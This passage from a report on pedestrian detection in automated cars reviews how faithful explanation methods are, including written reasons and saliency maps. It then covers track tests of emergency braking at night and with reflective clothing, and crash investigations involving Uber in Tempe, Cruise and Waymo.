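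Training can improve the match between a model's stated reasons and its path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, rewarding the model only for the quality of its reasons raised their grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the consistency between reasons and path from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised consistency to 0.85 and reduced the path error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. A requirement for clear or convincing explanations could therefore make them less accurate accounts of the driving unless it also covers whether the car acts on them.

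The score of 0.85 is less reassuring than it looks, because training rewarded the model for passing the same kind of check. Alpamayo-1.5, the model that followed its stated direction in fewer than half of the scenes, is a later model also trained with reinforcement learning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate critic model scores how faithful the reasons are and the driving model trains on that score.

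Developers can also force the car to follow the text. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to convert the stated actions into a path, and 8 of 10 models drove better as a result. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which had driven best before this change. This kind of interpretability lowered their scores by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) separates describing the scene from planning the path. One model lists facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light, and these facts act as explicit constraints on the planner. An auditor can then check which facts changed the path. Whether the constraints improve the driving depends on where and how developers apply them.

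### Heat maps that ignore the model

The main doubt about post-hoc explanations is whether they are faithful to the detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the heat maps. This erased what the network had learned, so a heat map that explained the learning should have changed completely.

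Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. These methods tend to trace the edges in an image regardless of what the network has learned. An assessor who saw a child's outline in such a map might conclude that the detector had recognised the child, even though a detector with random weights could have produced nearly the same map. Other methods, such as plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test.

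Passing that test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. A further test hides the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe an experiment in which Shrikumar and colleagues did this with handwritten digits. A large fall suggests that the model used those pixels, but it does not show that a person can learn anything useful from seeing them.

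### What people learn from explanations

Explanations can help people with simple tasks, but finding an unknown fault in a vision model is harder. In one simple task, from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite, people recruited online used explanations to choose the best of several text classifiers.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained networks on images in which an irrelevant signal, such as a tag or a blurred background, revealed the correct label, so they knew that the networks relied on it. They then tested heat maps, a concept-based method, and a method that lists the most influential training images. These methods did poorly when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal had no clear location, as with blur. Heat maps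 also sometimes wrongly suggested that a network relied on an irrelevant signal.

In pedestrian detection, a heat map might therefore help an engineer who already suspects that the detector relies on zebra crossings. An engineer who doesn't suspect a fault could look at hundreds of maps without noticing it, particularly if it concerns lighting or contrast.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) measured how well people understood a model by how well they could predict its answers. About 1,150 participants studied examples of a model's answers, some with heat maps, and then predicted its answers on new images. Heat maps helped when the model had learned an obvious bias, such as telling huskies from wolves by the background. They did not help people predict the model's mistakes on ImageNet photographs. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's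 answer, but not how they influenced it. If the map highlights a child whom the detector missed, the engineer still doesn't know why the detector's score was low.

Newer methods are meant to fill this gap by showing what the model responds to as well as where. *CRAFT* (Fel et al., 2023) extracts recurring visual concepts from a trained network and shows people example patches of each. On the same kind of prediction test, it improved on earlier methods in two of three scenarios. This is progress, but the task was simplified and did not involve engineers repairing a detector.

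Models designed to be readable also need to be tested with people. *HIVE* (2022), by Kim and colleagues, tested two heat-map-style methods and two prototype networks with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When asked to pick the correct answer from four, each shown with its explanation, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their judgements of which image patches looked alike also differed from the prototype networks' similarity scores. A prototype network's explanation can therefore accurately reflect its calculation and still mislead a reader, who may assume that the network matched a shape when it matched a colour.

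Most of these participants were lay people looking at one image at a time. An engineer who can sort thousands of missed detections by distance, lighting and clothing has much more information, and might use a heat map as one clue among many. The studies are stronger evidence against accepting a convincing heat map as proof of safety than against using heat maps to suggest further tests.

### Delay, memory and labels

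A heat map need not slow the car down, because engineers can produce it later from a recorded image. Some methods are slow, but that rarely matters after the drive. For example, a method that hides different parts of an image 4,000 times must run the detector 4,000 times, which takes 40 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. Readable models and written reasons are part of the system that runs in the car, so their drawbacks also affect it on the road.

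| Approach | Possible cost in the car | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | None if run afterwards | Computing time and false reassurance |
| Concept bottleneck | Some accuracy, though *AnyBottle* reports none | Concept labels, unless the method finds its own concepts |
| Prototype network | At most 1 point of accuracy in *OPAL* | Inspecting the stored examples |
| Written reasons | Delay, if the car waits for the text | Written reasons for the training data |

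Generating reasons can add a significant delay. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to write its reasons and plan a path, compared with 29 for a version that only plans. At 70 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. For the model that Lu and colleagues tested, the extra delay was 142 milliseconds, or 2.8 metres at the same speed.

Generating written reasons requires little extra memory if a developer already uses a large model to plan the drive, but a great deal if the developer needs only a pedestrian detector. The model tested by Lu and colleagues, which plans the whole drive, has 3.9 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as SMIRK's detector, and takes up about 7.8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The ability to write text adds only about 0.05 billion parameters.

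Labelling by hand is expensive because ten concepts for each of 100,000 pedestrians would require a million labels. Developers of driving models increasingly use other AI models to label data, and the data for Alpamayo-R1 include reasons for 700,000 video clips.

Estimates of how reliable such labels are differ widely. Song and colleagues had experts review about 5,000 machine-written explanations, and only two needed replacing. Reviewers for Chembu and colleagues corrected 46% of 3,189 machine-made diagrams of what was affecting the car, most often because the model had named something irrelevant as a cause. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Song and colleagues asked the model to explain the path a human driver had actually taken, so reviewers could accept an explanation because it was plausible. The reviewers of the diagrams had to judge, for each object, whether the car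 would have behaved differently if that object had been absent.

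## Track tests, crashes and investigations

Most of the evidence on detectors' faults comes from recorded images and simulators. A car on sale may also have radar, and tracking software that bridges gaps between images, and either could make up for a weak detector. Track tests and crashes show whether the whole car stops, but they involve far fewer pedestrians than an audit, and a car can fail to stop for reasons unrelated to its detector.

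### Adults and children on the test track

The American Automobile Association, a motoring club, tested the 2019 Chevrolet Malibu, Honda Accord, Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry for its report *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019). At 20 mph (32 km/h) in daylight, the cars avoided a crossing adult dummy in 40% of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89% of runs at 20 mph and in every run at 30 mph (48 km/h).

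These figures are weak evidence that the detectors were worse at recognising children, because parked cars hid the child dummy until the last moment and no adult dummy came out from the same place.

Current ratings also don't isolate the difference between how cars respond to children and to adults. *Front crash prevention* describes the tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. A child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while adult dummies cross the road or stand in it in the dark. If a car scores differently on the two, the cause could be the light, the parked vehicles or the dummy's size. The US braking rule also tests the child dummy only in daylight. To measure the difference between children and adults, testers would have to put both dummies through identical runs.

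### Braking at night

In 2019, the four cars AAA tested at night hit the adult dummy in all 16 runs, without slowing down or warning the driver. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the test with newer versions of the same models. The cars approached at 40 km/h on low beams, with no street lighting, and avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. The Camry stopped in every run, while the Malibu stopped in only one of five.

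Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed a larger set of track data in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, covering 5,894 IIHS trials of 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the cars could brake in time for an adult dummy at up to 67 km/h by day, but only up to 49 km/h at night on low beams. With high beams, they did as well at night as by day. The researchers excluded trials in which the car did not brake at all, so these speeds apply only to trials in which the car responded to the dummy.

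Crash records show the same weakness at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) cites earlier research in which automatic braking for pedestrians reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to figures that AAA quotes. A developer could therefore report a real reduction in crashes even if its system does little to prevent deaths at night.

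### Reflective clothing

Kidd and Spivey tested whether clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians also helps automatic braking. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to 20 lux, the level US road authorities recommend.

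Over 167 trials, the Forester hit the dummy 2% of the time, the CR-V 84% and the CX-5 88%. The CR-V never slowed for the jacket or the strips, even on a lit crosswalk, where it did slow for plain black or white clothes. The CX-5 never slowed for the strips either. Without street lighting, the jacket increased the CX-5's average speed reduction from 30% to 53%, but under 20 lux the car slowed more for plain black clothes (84%) than for the jacket (62%).

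Buyers could not have learned this from the ratings. The insurance news site Carrier Management (2025) reports that the Forester had earned the highest grade in the institute's earlier night test and the CR-V the second-highest, "advanced". The dummies in that test always wore a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that such standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly.

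The strips in that study were not real workwear, so AAA used a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the US standard for people who work on roads. This table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy:

| Model | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
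| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The totals suggest that high-visibility clothing helps slightly, but the Accord did worse with it. The car gave no warning and did not brake in any night run with that clothing, though it responded in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would still fall in the ordinary-clothes runs by chance about 8% of the time. AAA's result for the Accord is therefore inconclusive on its own, but it matches what Kidd and Spivey found with another Honda.

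Some runs counted as "avoided" were near misses. The test drivers lifted off the accelerator within half a second of a warning, as an alert driver might. In the daylight runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla's emergency braking never came on, and the car avoided the dummy three times only because it slows down when the driver lifts off. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, the emergency braking did come on, and the car stopped 4 to 10 centimetres from the dummy in its four successful runs.

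*ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports the most recent follow-up, which included child dummies. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested six cars in the dark: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six stopped for an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when it wore standard reflective workwear. All six also detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school satchel. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing running out from behind a parked car.

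ADAC gave each car its own reference speed, so the results can't be used to rank the six models. They show how each car responds to different clothing, and for the child the difference is stark. All six cars could have passed a fairness test that compared children with adults in ordinary clothes, although many parents choose reflective clothing for the walk to school because it is safer. ADAC still advises people to wear it, since it makes them much easier for human drivers to see.

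The results resemble those for SMIRK's simulated construction worker, but the cause may be different. SMIRK's detector found the worker, and a separate check rejected him. In the real cars, the reflections might dazzle the camera, or, as Kidd and Spivey suggest, the detector might register bright strips instead of a person. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. If so, updates could fix many of the faults. Testers outside the company cannot determine the cause because they see only whether the car brakes. The manufacturer's engineers could check whether the detector returned a box and what score it had.

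Test programmes are starting to vary their conditions. In a December 2024 version of its frontal-collision protocol, Euro NCAP (2024) adds a "robustness layer" of more complex variations to its standard tests. But in October 2026, according to Hesse, the prescribed scenarios still did not include reflective clothing of the kind ADAC used.

### What the car's log revealed in Tempe

After a real crash, investigators can sometimes see the software's intermediate results. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

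The car's sensors had noticed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The main entries for her in the system's log, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out, were as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
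| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It needed several positions to calculate a speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It therefore did not predict, until 1.2 seconds before the impact, that she would cross in front of the car.

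The system never labelled her a pedestrian. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model used a nearby crosswalk as a feature for recognising pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

A fault in the braking logic also delayed the car's response. Uber's engineers had wanted to avoid braking for false alarms, so the system waited one second after recognising an emergency before it acted, which left only 0.2 seconds before impact.

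The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was still about 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first labelled her a bicycle. By the earlier estimate, it needed 33 metres to stop. An audit that scored the detector on single images would have correctly counted each wrong label as a missed pedestrian, but the count would not have been very informative, because the car could have stopped even with the wrong label if the tracking software had kept a record of her path.

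This reconstruction relied on four recorded outputs: the label, the tracked positions and speed, the predicted path, and the car's planned response. Each was a timestamped message from one component to the next, so the investigators could find the faulty step without understanding how any neural network worked internally. They could not tell from the log why the label kept changing, but engineers could repair the tracking without knowing. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second wait. The company told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

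The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the operator in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone and failed to monitor the road, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving.

### Whether an end-to-end system would leave the same record

An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Its developer could record all the network's internal numbers, but nobody has assigned any of them a meaning such as "bicycle" or "stationary". After a crash like the one in Tempe, an investigator would have the images and the car's path but would not know which of three faults had occurred, each needing a different repair: the network failed to detect Herzberg, detected her but predicted that she would stand still, or predicted her movement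 correctly but planned a bad response.

Many end-to-end systems produce readable outputs, such as lane maps or written reasons, but the experiments on written reasons showed that the car's path does not necessarily depend on them. Uber's planning software, by contrast, used the labels and tracks in the log, so an error in them affected what the car did next.

Investigators could instead rerun the crash with changes, for example without the bicycle or with a crosswalk. This would not identify an internal step as clearly as the Tempe log did. It also requires the original sensor data and the exact software version, which usually only the company has.

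For crash investigation, a log of the outputs the car uses may be more useful than an interpretable detector. Even if every component had been a black box, the NTSB could have reached the same conclusion about tracking from the same messages between components. A concept-based detector feeding an uninterpretable planner would have given the NTSB much less evidence.

### Cruise and the control of evidence

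In the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the software also lost information about a person it had sensed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Engineers working for Cruise's outside lawyers reconstructed what happened from the car's data. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after one. A side camera had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. A person partly under a car looks very different from the upright pedestrians in most test sets, so a low miss rate in ordinary traffic would not have revealed this fault.

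The greater problem was Cruise's reporting to regulators. Its early reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports.

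Investigators used detailed records to explain the automated-driving failures in Tempe and San Francisco. Both cases drew unusual public attention, so we can't infer from them that companies normally keep or share such records. A requirement for interpretable logs would therefore also need to specify who may read them and how soon.

### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

More recent investigations concern Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that autumn, some of them after the company had updated its software. In December, Waymo issued a software recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in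 January 2026.

Nobody reported an injury in these cases, and they do not show that Waymo's detectors miss children, because a car can detect every child and still misread the bus's signals or apply the traffic rule wrongly. Such errors still endanger children, who may cross without looking when they get off a bus. The cases also show the value of evidence from outside the company. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could tell that the problem continued without relying on Waymo.

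On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

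If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked well in this crash. But the comparison assumes a driver approaching at the same speed, and a careful driver might have slowed down earlier near a school. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes this question. No detector can detect a child hidden behind an SUV, so for this kind of crash, a requirement on approach speed would protect children more than a limit on the miss-rate gap.

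### Fleet data on pedestrians

Company and insurance data suggest that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's crash rates were 68% lower, a figure not specific to pedestrians, and called for a better system for tracking safety as driverless cars spread. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have on comparable roads.

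These differences are large, but the headline figures are averages over all pedestrians and are not broken down by age, gender or skin tone. The standard crash reports that companies send to NHTSA have no separate fields for these traits. A report's narrative may mention a child, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep narratives confidential.

Even with complete labels, there would be too few injuries to tell whether some groups face more risk. Suppose a fleet has injured eight pedestrians, one of them a child. Children then make up 12.5% of the injured, but with so few cases their long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Finding out from injuries takes longer for safer fleets because they injure people less often.

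### Why casualties do not measure detectors

Ordinary road statistics contain far more casualties, but most reflect human driving. In the Swedish figures that SMIRK's developers used, adult men died as pedestrians about 1.8 times as often per head as adult women. The audits found that detectors missed men and women at similar rates by day and missed more women at night, so attributing the gap in deaths to detectors would wrongly suggest that they are worse at finding men. Men may walk more at night, on faster roads or after drinking, and the statistics do not separate these explanations.

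The missing quantity is each group's exposure, here the number of dangerous encounters with cars:

injuries = dangerous encounters × share in which the car injures the person

In this invented example, children make up a fifth of the population:

| | Dangerous encounters | Share injured | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Adults | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |

A child in danger is twice as likely to be injured as an adult, but the casualty figures don't reveal this disparity because children account for 18% of the injuries, slightly less than their share of the population. Conversely, if children had 4,000 dangerous encounters and a 1% risk in each, they would suffer 40 injuries, but the higher count would not be evidence of unequal detection.

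Knowing the exposure would still not isolate the detector's effect, because the second factor also includes speed, braking and how badly a given impact injures someone. Better braking can also change the casualty figures without changing fairness between groups. If automatic braking prevents crashes mainly by day, when most children are out, the share of adults among the remaining victims will rise.

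Operators could study detection directly without waiting for injuries. A driverless car passes nearly everyone safely, and its log contains the distance at which it first recognised each person. Once the car is close enough for a reliable view, software or annotators could estimate the person's height or age group and follow the track back to the first detection. With enough encounters, the operator could compare how early its cars recognise children and adults in the same light and at the same speed, and count how often labels changed or tracks disappeared. No operator appears to publish such figures.
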